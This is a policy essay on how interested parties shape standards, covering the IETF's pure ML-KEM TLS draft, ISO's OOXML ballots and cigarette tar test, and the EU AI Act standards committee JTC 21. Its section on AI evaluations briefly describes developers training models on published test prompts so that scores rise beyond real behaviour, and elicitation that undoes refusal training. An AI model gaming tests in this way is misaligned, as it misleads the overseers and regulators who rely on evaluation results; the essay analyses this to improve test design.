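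Bernstein appealed to the IAB in April 2026, objecting in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (2026) that neither Wouters nor the steering group had defined consensus before finding it. The IAB denied the appeal on 30 June. According to a clarification quoted in the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), it did not find that the chairs had exceeded their discretion. This is a low bar, since a chair can misjudge a group without exceeding the discretion that the rules allow. The appeals process has four steps, but at none of them did someone new to the dispute go through the objections and decide whether the group had answered each one.

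The chairs had also put Bernstein's posts under moderation for 30 days in October 2025, citing disruptive behaviour. They did so again during the final round of comments, when each post could wait up to two business days for approval. Open lists need moderators, and his complaints were long and accusatory, but the people judging whether his objections had been answered also controlled when he could post them.

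### Three last calls and a fraction

A working group makes a "last call" for comments before it sends a document to the steering group. This draft needed three such calls, and the best account of the third is *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* by Ivezic (2026), a consultant on quantum security.

| Round | Closed | Participants for and against, and who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
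| Adoption call | 15 April 2025 | 23 for, 6 against, 1 ambivalent (Wouters) | Chairs declared consensus to adopt |
| First last call | 26 November 2025 | Fewer for and more against than in the adoption call (Bernstein) | Chairs found no consensus to publish the draft as it stood |
| Second last call | 27 February 2026 | 21 for, 22 against (Bernstein) | A third last call followed |
| Third last call | 8 July 2026 | "Roughly 7/10" in favour among established participants and experts (the chairs) | Chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July |

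Opposition improved the draft between these rounds. After the first round, the author added text on when to use ML-KEM alone, and in the notice for the second, *WG Last Call* (2026), the chairs asked people who had wanted that text whether it satisfied them. One critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, said that a later version had resolved his technical objections. After the third, the author added the definition of N and a warning about random numbers in response to another participant, Jacob Appelbaum. But Lange wrote in July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, called his objection blocking, but the IETF's rules give no participant a veto.

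Repeated calls favour a document's supporters. They can try again after a failure, while opponents must turn up and restate their case every time, as Bernstein complained. The second call had some justification because it asked about specific new text. A standards body could require any repeat call to do the same.

By the third call, both sides had reason to worry that the other was bringing in supporters. A message in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* presented the call to outsiders as a vote that closed on 8 July. Dukhovni replied that the call was not exactly a vote, and that public campaigns for "votes" from people who had never taken part had substantially undermined it. Opponents suspected the NSA of sending its own supporters.

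The chairs responded much as Resnick's guidance suggests. More people supported publication than opposed it, but Joseph Salowey, the chair who announced the result, said raw counts could not establish rough consensus. The chairs therefore looked at people who had taken part before or had shown expertise, and estimated that about seven in ten of them supported publication.

Nobody outside can check this, though it may well be right. Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the figures and the method behind them. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that no fixed threshold defined rough consensus, and that the chairs did "not intend to release any further detailed analysis". Ivezic considers the decision to publish defensible but faults the chairs for giving a fraction without showing how they reached it. Wouters's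 count from 2025 is a better model because he named all 30 people, so Bernstein could dispute individual entries.

*Last Call* (IESG, 2026) invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August. The decisions that the IESG (2026) listed up to 25 August did not include the draft, but by early November it had cleared the steering group and was awaiting publication by the RFC Editor.

### Taking a refused proposal elsewhere

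The TLS working group had refused an earlier request for weaker encryption. Banks and other operators of large data centres had been recording encrypted traffic on their own networks and decrypting it later with a server's long-term key, to trace faults and detect fraud. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, prevented this by having the two computers use fresh keys for each connection. The operators' supporters proposed letting a server reuse one key, and later proposed an extension that both ends would have to accept. Critics answered that anyone who obtained the key could then read every recorded connection. In March 2018, after a debate at a meeting in London, the chairs found no consensus to take on the work.

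Later that year the European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, published a variant of TLS 1.3 in which the server reuses its key. ETSI first called it eTLS. The IETF objected that people would confuse it with TLS, and ETSI renamed it Enterprise Transport Security.

Economists call this forum shopping. Simcoe describes a theory by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole in which a company takes its technology to the friendliest standards body whose approval will still persuade users. The need to persuade users limits the tactic. ETSI could publish the variant but could not call it TLS, and a bank that wanted it had to find software makers willing to support it.

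The prospect of forum shopping also weakens a body's power to refuse. Wouters and Dukhovni both argued, in effect, that if the IETF did not specify the use of ML-KEM alone, others would, and they might leave out the warnings. The two cases suggest a rough trade-off. When the IETF refused the banks, it kept the weaker variant out of its own protocol but lost control of the variant's text. Publishing the ML-KEM draft let it keep control of the warnings but gave the weaker option the standing of an RFC. Refusal probably works better when most of an option's value comes from the IETF's name, and publication when software already includes the option.

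AI developers will have plenty of forums to choose from, including ISO, the European bodies, national agencies and industry groups. But whoever makes a safety standard compulsory can limit forum shopping by naming the one standard it will accept, rather than accepting any "recognised" standard, which encourages the practice.

### Open entry in AI standards

The IETF let its critics take part without a fee, a nomination or an employer's permission. That avoids several of the barriers that the Ada Lovelace Institute listed for civil society groups, and in the ML-KEM case it brought in expert objections that improved the text. But a large AI developer could also ask hundreds of employees to write in, and a campaign group could ask its subscribers, so a chair who simply counted emails would be measuring how many people each side had recruited.

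Weighing comments by expertise solves this problem better for encryption than it would for AI. Many independent cryptographers work at universities and can examine ML-KEM because its design is public. Far fewer people outside the AI companies have tested a frontier model in depth. If the chairs of an AI working group counted only established participants with proven expertise, they might unintentionally exclude most of the people who do not work for an assessed party.

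Written reasons matter more than any tally under these conditions. Chairs could publish a list of the main objections, stating who raised each one and what the group changed in response, or why it changed nothing. An appeal could then go to someone who had taken no position on the draft, and that person could check the list against the public emails. This would have taken the TLS chairs a few days' work in April 2025, far less time than they and other IETF officials spent on the appeals that followed.

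## Running national ballots and choosing test methods: ISO

At ISO, national standards bodies vote on questions that the IETF leaves to its chairs. A company seeking a particular result can try to win over these bodies, or it can supply the experts who write the draft. Microsoft's campaign for its Office Open XML document format shows how companies compete for national votes, while the standard test for tar in cigarettes shows how much they can gain by writing the test method.

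### How a draft passes

ISO and the IEC share a rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives. A new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, according to Rossi's *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (2026).

Under the new edition, ISO/IEC (2026), a national body chooses its status on each committee. A participating member, or P-member, has to vote and contribute to meetings, while an observer may attend and comment. P-members appoint experts to the working groups that write drafts, and those experts act in a personal capacity, not as their country's delegates. The committee comments on the draft until its chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. Then every national body in the organisation, observer or not, may vote on it, for 12 weeks on the "enquiry draft" and usually for another six on the final one. Both ballots have the same two conditions:

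- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither does a vote against that comes without technical comments.

Suppose 50 national bodies vote yes or no, and 30 of them are P-members. Eleven P-members can block a draft by voting no, because the other 19 are only 63 percent of the 30. Any 13 of the 50 bodies can also block it. When a revision fails, the old edition stays in force while the committee decides what to do, so a blocking minority can stop the committee from loosening a strict edition or tightening a lax one.

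ISO requires a two-thirds majority of the voting P-members to start a revision that widens a standard's scope. It sets no special threshold for narrowing the scope, so a simple majority is apparently enough to start that kind of revision, although the finished text still has to pass the ballots.

ISO used to review every standard at least once every five years. The new edition keeps that limit only for first editions. After that, a committee can confirm a standard unchanged for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it likes. It may start a revision earlier, but a test that assessed parties have learned to pass could now go unrevised for much longer.

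Only national bodies can appeal, so a consumer group that has lost the argument in its own country cannot. National bodies can object on grounds of safety, health or the environment as well as procedure, which is broader than the International Code Council allows. But an appeal about a draft must raise a question of principle or a threat to ISO's reputation. Outsiders also see little of the debate. The press may not attend meetings, participants may not comment publicly on positions that others took, and the committee's staff must destroy any recording once the members approve the minutes.

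### Who pays the experts

ISO does not pay the experts who write its standards, so their employers usually cover their time. An earlier edition of the Directives, reproduced by Metanorma, listed travel and the value of experts' time among the costs of the work, alongside spending by national bodies. The current rules forbid meeting hosts from charging participants and encourage remote attendance. These rules help a small charity pay for travel, but not for the months of reading and drafting between meetings.

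The attendance rules may also favour companies. A P-member counts as persistently inactive if it misses two committee meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work. A national body with no money for travel can avoid that status by appointing somebody whose employer will pay, and that employer is often an assessed party.

### The Office Open XML ballots

Office Open XML is the file format behind Microsoft's Word and Excel. Ecma International, a private standards organisation, published it as a standard in December 2006 and sent it to ISO through a "fast-track procedure" (EDRi, *OOXML*, 2007). ISO already had a standard for office documents, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Neither was a safety standard, but the ballots worked in the same way as those on safety standards.

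In August 2007 the Swedish Standards Institute met to decide Sweden's position on the format. Anyone could join the institute, and a place in the working group cost 17,000 kronor, about 2,500 dollars (Krantz, *Hijacked OOXML vote*). Members told McNevin (2007, *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote*) that the number of voters had risen from 9 to 34 in two weeks. McNevin reported that 23 new companies had joined, all of them Microsoft partners, and that all 23 voted for the format. These figures leave two of the new voters unaccounted for. The vote was 25 in favour, 6 against and 3 abstentions (The Register, 2007, *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote*). At Krantz's price, the 23 places would have cost less than 60,000 dollars.

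A Microsoft employee in Sweden had written to partners offering "marketing contributions" if they joined and voted, according to Neowin's *Swedes invalidate OOXML vote over fraud allegations*. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that a Microsoft manager in Sweden confirmed the incident. Microsoft said the offer breached company policy, and that it had told the two recipients to ignore it and had informed the institute.

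The institute annulled the vote within days. According to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007), its stated reason was evidence that one participant had voted more than once, not the email, and Sweden abstained because there was no time for a second meeting. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) mentions three conflicting accounts of the reason for the annulment. The improper offer has been admitted, but the claim that it bought any votes remains an allegation.

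Microsoft's *Open XML* defends the rest of the company's conduct by saying that IBM had also been contacting companies, that Google had also joined the Swedish institute late, and that the partners were free to vote as they chose. It argues that the rules allowed both sides to recruit interested organisations. They did, and this is the main problem with the Swedish procedure, which let whichever side recruited more companies in the last fortnight decide the country's vote.

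The international ballot on Office Open XML closed on 2 September 2007. Galli (2007) reported in *Office Open XML Down but Not Out* that only 53 percent voted in favour, short of the necessary two-thirds. Sweden's vote could not have changed that result. Edge (2007) noted in *OOXML loses a battle* that eleven countries had changed their voting class at the last minute.

A change of membership class can decide a ballot even if no member changes its vote. In the example of 50 voters, suppose the P-members vote 19 to 11 in favour and the observers 19 to 1. The draft fails because only 63 percent of the P-members support it. If three observers who support it become P-members before the ballot closes, the P-member vote becomes 22 to 11, exactly two-thirds, and the draft passes. The new Directives still let a national body change its status at any time, with a waiting period only for those that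 lost P-membership through inactivity. A committee revising a safety standard could reasonably ask ISO to freeze membership when a ballot opens.

After a meeting in early 2008 to resolve comments on the text, national bodies could change their votes. The Czech Republic, Denmark and Finland were among those that changed to yes, according to ABC News' *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*. This time 75 percent of the P-members voted in favour and 14 percent of all votes were against, so the format passed. The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals that August and published the standard in November. Critics attributed the result to lobbying, while supporters could point to the corrections made between the ballots. Both may have played a part.

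ISO has since tightened the route that the format took. Under the 2026 rules, an outside organisation first needs two-thirds of the voting P-members to recognise it as a submitter, then two-thirds again to start adopting a particular document. If the comments show that the text needs immediate changes, the adoption stops or the document goes through the ordinary process.

### The cigarette test

The tobacco industry had much less need to win ballots, because it wrote the drafts. Laboratories measure tar and nicotine with a machine that smokes the cigarette. In ISO's standard test, the machine takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, as *Approaches for the design of reduced toxicant emission cigarettes* describes.

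Many filters have a ring of tiny holes in the paper around them. When the machine puffs, air enters through the holes and dilutes the smoke, which lowers the reading. But smokers cover some of the holes with their lips and fingers and take bigger or more frequent puffs to get the nicotine they want. *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*, a study of Australian cigarettes, concludes that people who smoke ventilated cigarettes generally do not inhale less smoke.

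The companies knew about this gap, and in the 1980s they argued about it in front of ISO. British American Tobacco sold a brand called Barclay, whose filter had four air channels along its sides. The machine measured 1 milligram of tar, but 5 when the channels were blocked. Its competitor Philip Morris objected that the test did not suit this filter. British American Tobacco replied that all ventilated cigarettes gave smokers more than they gave the machine. By 1989 the two had agreed to develop a new test for channelled filters that did not change the readings of ordinary ventilated cigarettes. By Stigler's logic, an opponent with a large stake can prevent capture. Philip Morris had a large stake, but it also sold ventilated cigarettes, so it had no reason to press for a test that would raise everyone's readings.

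### Who wrote the method

Most of this is public only because lawsuits in the United States forced the tobacco companies to release their internal documents. The documents also show how the companies worked through CORESTA, an industry research organisation that developed and tested methods before ISO's tobacco committee considered them. In a 1993 letter, a Philip Morris employee estimated that about 80 percent of the ISO committee came from the industry, and said he thought it best to do the technical work in CORESTA and then have ISO endorse it. At the committee's 1995 meeting, only 7 of the 52 people present identified themselves as representing a national standards body, apart from two from the secretariat.

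In 1996, government laboratories wanted to take part in work on a test for hand-rolled cigarettes. CORESTA's scientists planned to choose the method before inviting the laboratories to help validate it. Validation checks whether different laboratories get the same reading from the same cigarette, not whether that reading is relevant to smokers.

The clearest example of a loosened test is the ISO method for measuring tar in cigarettes. A 1990 European directive set a limit of 15 milligrams of tar per cigarette, with a later date for compliance. A Philip Morris executive wrote in a 1993 memo that the company had expected the limit since 1988 and had assembled a team from 23 markets to harmonise the different national tests. The resulting ISO method lowered readings by about 1 milligram. The reading for Marlboro sold in Europe fell from about 15.5 to about 14.5 milligrams, which brought it into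 compliance without any change to the limit or the cigarette.

### The industry's defence

*The Development and Significance of Standards for Smoking-Machine Methodology* (Baker, 2014), which a tobacco research journal accepted in 2001 and put online much later, gives a different account. A government agency, the US Federal Trade Commission, set the first standard for smoking machines in 1966, and CORESTA published its similar method only in 1969. Small differences between national methods made tar readings vary by about 10 percent, and ISO removed these differences in 1991 after many laboratories had compared results.

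Baker's account and the memo agree on most of the facts, since a drop of 1 milligram from 15.5 is about 6 percent. Harmonising the tests was a sensible aim, and some countries' readings would have moved whichever method ISO chose. But in the memo the company also records that it changed the test in order to meet a limit. Companies rarely write this down, and it shows the intent that Carpenter and Moss look for.

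Baker also argued that the readings were only ever meant for comparing cigarettes smoked under identical conditions, not for predicting what a person inhales. Health scientists had themselves asked for lower-tar cigarettes since the 1950s, and smokers who switched to them compensated only partly, so they took in less.

Comparing brands under identical conditions is useful only if the gap between the machine reading and what smokers inhale is about the same for every brand. Ventilation makes this gap larger for some brands than for others, as it did for Barclay, so the readings can misstate how brands rank as well as how much smokers inhale. If low-tar cigarettes had reduced smokers' intake by much, their health should have improved. Tobacco in Australia's *Measuring emissions and exposure to tobacco products* reports that lower machine readings are not associated with a lower risk of cancer.

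### What regulators did next

Canada adopted a second, more intense test, in which the machine takes a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds with all the ventilation holes blocked. It draws 110 millilitres a minute, compared with 35 in the old test. A World Health Organization study group recommended the intense test in 2004. ISO's tobacco committee set up a working group on a new test in 2007, after a British proposal (ISO 2014), but published an intense method only in October 2018, as a separate standard (ISO 2018). The old test remained in force, and European law still relied on it.

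The intense test is not obviously right either. Hammond, Wiebel and colleagues (2007), in *Revising the machine smoking regime for cigarette emissions*, examined data on 238 Canadian brands and concluded that no alternative, including the Canadian one, was better at representing smokers or predicting their exposure. They advised regulators to remove the numbers from cigarette packets and to answer several basic questions before using any machine test to set limits. ISO acknowledges in its standard for the old test (ISO, 2014) that "No machine smoking regime can represent all human smoking behaviour".

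European law now limits a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 of nicotine and 10 of carbon monoxide, measured by ISO's methods. In 2018 the Dutch public health institute tested cigarettes with the filter holes covered and found far higher readings. DutchNews.nl's *Cigarette testing method may downplay tar, nicotine content, court rules* (2022) put the worst tar result at 26 times the legal norm. That can hardly be right, since it would mean 260 milligrams of tar from less than a gram of tobacco. The figure more likely compares a brand's result with its own reading in the standard test. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), on a site run by the foundation that brought the resulting court case, puts the average in real use at two to three times the standard reading.

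That foundation, Youth Smoking Prevention, asked the Dutch product safety authority to enforce the limits. The authority refused because it considered itself bound by the prescribed method, according to NL Times' *Cigarette sales do not comply with Dutch law* (2022), and three rulings followed.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | EU Court of Justice | The ISO method binds manufacturers, but not the public, because the EU never published it in its Official Journal |
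| November 2022 | Rotterdam District Court | The method conflicts with the directive because it takes too little account of the holes that smokers cover |
| April 2026 | EU Court of Justice | The foundation had seen the ISO standards, so it cannot rely on any other method |

The last ruling also requires the EU to give people free access to standards that its health laws depend on (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). Free access will help outsiders check cigarettes against the ISO method but not challenge the method itself. The case has gone back to a Dutch appeals tribunal, and the foundation hopes for a revision of the directive. The European Commission has declined to confirm a December date for its proposal (Clearing the Air, *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*). ISO's catalogue has listed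 both smoking tests as due for revision since June 2026.

TabakNee's *EC ordered to tackle rigged cigarette at EU Court hearing* reports that a lawyer at an earlier hearing argued that a new test would need new limits, because legislators set the existing ones with the old test in mind. Many cigarettes would fail the 10-milligram limit if the machine covered the filter holes. Assessed parties can use this argument to defend a weak test indefinitely, but regulators can answer it by revising the test and the limit together.

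### The same choices in AI evaluations

An evaluation of an AI model also uses a standard procedure in place of real users. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which wrote the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard used to certify AI companies, follows the same voting rules as the tobacco committee. If it or the European committees write tests for dangerous capabilities, they will have to make at least three choices that can decide a result before anyone discusses the limit. The numbers below are invented.

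Whoever picks the test prompts can determine whether a chatbot passes. For example, a chatbot might refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests when users ask directly and 60 percent when they disguise the request as fiction or homework. If the standard requires 95 percent overall, the chatbot passes with 95.1 percent when nine in ten test prompts are direct, but fails with 79.5 percent when only half are.

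Test results depend on how hard evaluators try to bring out a model's full ability, which they call "elicitation". It includes giving the model tools, rewording the task, allowing several attempts and undoing the training that makes it refuse. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A test that allows one attempt gives a success rate of 5 percent. A test that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success gives about 40 percent, and someone with bad intentions would be unlikely to stop after one attempt.

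A model completes at least four of the five steps of a cyberattack on every task, and all five on 8 percent of tasks. It scores 8 percent if only complete attacks count, and 82 percent if the score is the average share of steps completed. The first score might suit a model working alone, and the second a model helping someone who can do the last step.

AI testers face a harder problem than the smoking laboratories in one respect, because people who misuse a model look for whatever the test left out, whereas smokers cover the filter's ventilation holes without thinking. Developers can also train a model on prompts like those in a published test, which is the closest equivalent to drilling the holes. The model's score then improves much more than its behaviour elsewhere.

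When a revision changes the test itself, an assessor using the re-scoring method to measure loosening cannot work out from old scores what the new test would have found. Similarly, nobody could have calculated a cigarette's tar reading with the filter covered from a reading taken with it open. The assessor has to run the same models through both tests, so developers or a trusted third party must keep the old models available.

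Canada's practice of measuring cigarettes under both an ordinary and an intense regime would also suit AI. A standard could require one score for a model as the public uses it and another after testers have tried hard to elicit its capabilities, with a limit for each. The people who choose these two procedures should include some who do not work for a developer, and they need to be present when the committee chooses the method. If the government laboratories had joined CORESTA's work only to validate its test, they could have confirmed the readings to a tenth of a milligram without asking why the test left the filters' ventilation holes open.

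## Writing official AI standards: the European Union

ISO and the IEC publish voluntary AI standards. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing harmonised standards, which carry legal weight, to support the European Union's AI Act. These are first editions, so there is no older text to measure loosening against. But they set the level from which later revisions will start, and the assessed parties have helped to write them from the beginning.

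### What the AI Act leaves to a committee

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Much of it concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those used to rank job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must manage risks, use representative data and allow for human oversight. The Act rarely specifies how much is enough. For instance, any risk that remains after the provider's precautions must be "acceptable". *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, highlights that deciding what is acceptable is a question of values.

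Standards supply the missing detail, in four steps.

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. Their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. National standards bodies vote and comment on it during a public "enquiry", then normally vote again on the final text.
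3. The Commission checks the final text against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. From then on, any company that follows the standard has the presumption of conformity.

For most high-risk systems, the company assesses itself, so no outsider has to confirm that it followed the standard before the system goes on sale.

A standard for software that ranks job applicants could require the company selling it to run a set of bias checks and record the results, or it could limit how much more often the software may wrongly reject one group than another. A company can meet the first requirement and still sell a biased product. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to write the first kind, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. The problem is new to these bodies because, according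 to two academics the group cites, no earlier law had used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

### Getting into the room

JTC 21 dates from June 2021 and has five working groups. An expert normally joins through a national standards body, which often charges a membership fee. Each national body runs a "mirror committee" that decides the country's position. Experts in the working groups draft the text and speak for themselves, while the national delegations make the strategic decisions and vote.

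This arrangement benefits companies with branches in several European countries, because they can join the national body in each one. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions, "so you think there's consensus", but turned out to have the same line manager.

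The few national bodies that publish their AI committee's membership show a similar tilt. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places in France, the Netherlands and Britain (the British body still takes part in European standards). Civil society held 4 percent of the places in France and 2 of 89 in Britain. Fewer people do the work than are listed. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the subject and "maximum five" write the standards.

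Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed, so the post brings no extra vote, but the head can choose which points to press. Microsoft also hosted a plenary meeting in its Dublin office in February 2024. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) pointed out that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university hosted the next meeting.

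Most of the named critics in these interviews worked for consumer, civil liberties or trade union groups, and the rest of the testimony is largely anonymous. Hallensleben, who had less reason to exaggerate, also said that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups "mobilise everything they can".

### Two counts of the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who said they took part or whom colleagues had named as participants.

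| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, and nearly a quarter worked for American ones. The American firms could send several people each. Microsoft and IBM had four apiece, while most European companies had one. The consultants are the hardest to classify because they do not have to say publicly whom they represent.

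The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every name. It saw no reason to think that self-reporting favoured any kind of member, but that is doubtful, because consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise a seat on the committee.

The European Commission said the committee had more than 200 members and accepted that industry held the majority, which it called "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the count missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would then make up 39 percent of the committee if none of the 57 came from industry, and 68 percent if all of them did.

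A year later the European Commission gave a different figure. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This may not contradict the earlier count by much, since everyone outside companies and consultancies already made up 45 percent of that count. A handful of consultants who described themselves as independent would close the gap. Outsiders cannot check, because the results are on an online platform open only to people involved in the work.

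Neither count measures influence, because a committee could be half academics and still take most of its wording from five people who work on standards full time. Kris Shrishak, who took part for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first text.

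### The organisations that EU law funds

A 2012 regulation gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests a right to representation in European standards work. The EU pays one organisation to represent each of them. These are known as Annex III organisations, after the part of the regulation that sets the criteria for them. They cannot vote, but they can comment on drafts and argue in the working groups, where members seek consensus without a formal ballot.

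The amounts below are average annual EU grants, as the European Commission reports them. They cover all the organisation's standards work, of which AI is a small part.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
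| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

The largest grant goes to Small Business Standards, whose members may include many assessed parties, since small firms that sell high-risk software must also meet the standards. Small firms often disagree with large ones, and it helps to have a chair who does not work for a multinational. But Small Business Standards is not strictly a public-interest member, and the other three organisations together receive about 2.6 million euros a year to cover every subject from toys to telecoms.

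Participants face delays and heavy workloads as well as costs. Someone from a non-profit group told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the European trade union confederation, said that gathering her side's comments while also attending the meetings was a full-time job. Still, the civil society experts in the working groups believed they were improving the text. Dornier was waiting for the votes before judging whether their participation had made a difference.

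### The argument over ISO/IEC 42001

The best evidence about the content of the standards concerns the one for quality management, which covers the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. ISO and the IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001. According to an expert who sat on both the international and the European committee, American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. Companies that already followed it would then have had little more to do.

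In ISO/IEC 42001, "risk" means risk to the organisation, which a company may weigh against opportunity and profit, while in the AI Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the software that ranks applicants wrongly rejects more women than men, the company could, under the international definition, compare the chance of a lawsuit with the cost of retraining the model and decide to do nothing. Under the Act, it has to reduce the harm to the applicants whether or not they would sue.

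The European Commission ruled that the international standard could not meet the Act's requirement. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keep what fitted and replace the rest. This became EN 18286, the first standard written for the Act. The companies did not get the text they wanted, even though they had more people on the committee than any other group and a Microsoft employee edited both standards.

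The Act's definition of "risk" seems to have decided the matter, because it came from outside the standards process and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that defined the word differently. No comparable authority checked whether the smoking test from ISO's tobacco committee measured what smokers inhale before European law adopted the test.

The Commission's officials also attend JTC 21 as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. This is more supervision than most standards committees get. But the Commission checks whether a standard covers the Act's requirements, and does not consider itself free to change technical content that passes that test. Where the Act is vague, as with "acceptable" risk, officials may have little to compare the standard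 with.

Much of the wording also comes from ISO. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 had under way in autumn 2024 closely resembled international ones. Six of the seven international standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. The four funded organisations have no automatic place on the international committee, and attending both committees would double their costs. A company that lost the argument over ISO/IEC 42001 may therefore already have won others at the earlier, international stage, where hardly anyone from civil society was present.

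### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, by publishing the experts' affiliations, making consultants name their clients, releasing minutes and working documents, and improving the balance of interests.

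The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025 on 26 September. In her letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. The EU's Court of Justice had held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work on them in detail.

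The European Commission replied in February 2026 that it accepted responsibility for monitoring, and described the seven officials it had registered with the committee. It refused the request for expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems, along with its knowledge. That is a good reason to reject the conflict-of-interest rule, but not to keep affiliations secret, since publishing an employer's name excludes nobody. On publishing affiliations, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards bodies' business model.

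The reply also showed that the Commission could not see whom the experts worked for, because the platform its officials use lists only the national body that appointed each expert. An official who saw seven experts from seven countries agree would have no record that they shared an employer.

The secrecy rule is somewhat narrower than its critics suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory quoted a code of conduct that forbids participants to reveal other people's identity or affiliation. The full clause, which the Commission quoted, applies only when participants use information that is not in the official minutes and do not have consent. But the minutes are not public, so in practice outsiders learn little more than they would under a broader ban. Many private policy seminars have a similar rule. CEN and CENELEC responded, through the Commission, that they had gone beyond their usual practice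 by setting up a website and distributing a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, European Ombudsman Anjinho praised the Commission's cooperation but said important issues remained. The Court had ordered the disclosure of finished standards but had not decided whether the public may also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to require more openness.

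The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished standards was meaningful. She also urged the Commission to use its existing means to make the bodies' procedures more open, and attached suggestions. Two days later, the Ombudsman's news item *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) put that request in its headline.

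The finding clears the Commission of neglecting its duties, but it does not settle whether companies dominate JTC 21, because the Ombudsman has no authority over private standards bodies. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, so a list of members may never be published.

### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but none was ready. The enquiry on the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, was due to start in August 2025 and began in May 2026 (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*).

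In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up delayed AI standards. Small groups of already active experts would finish drafting the texts, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A standard that did well in its enquiry could skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) said that the committee would then address any enquiry comments in the next version, and called the measure temporary.

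Deferring comments to the next version of a standard favours organisations that can keep taking part until then. If a trade union persuaded its national body to object during the enquiry and the comment was deferred, the first edition would be published without the change, and the union would have to find staff to argue the point again in the revision. A large company would have to do the same but could spare the staff more easily.

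The first standard seems to have escaped this treatment. Its enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries could vote, while 17 partner and liaison organisations could only comment. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

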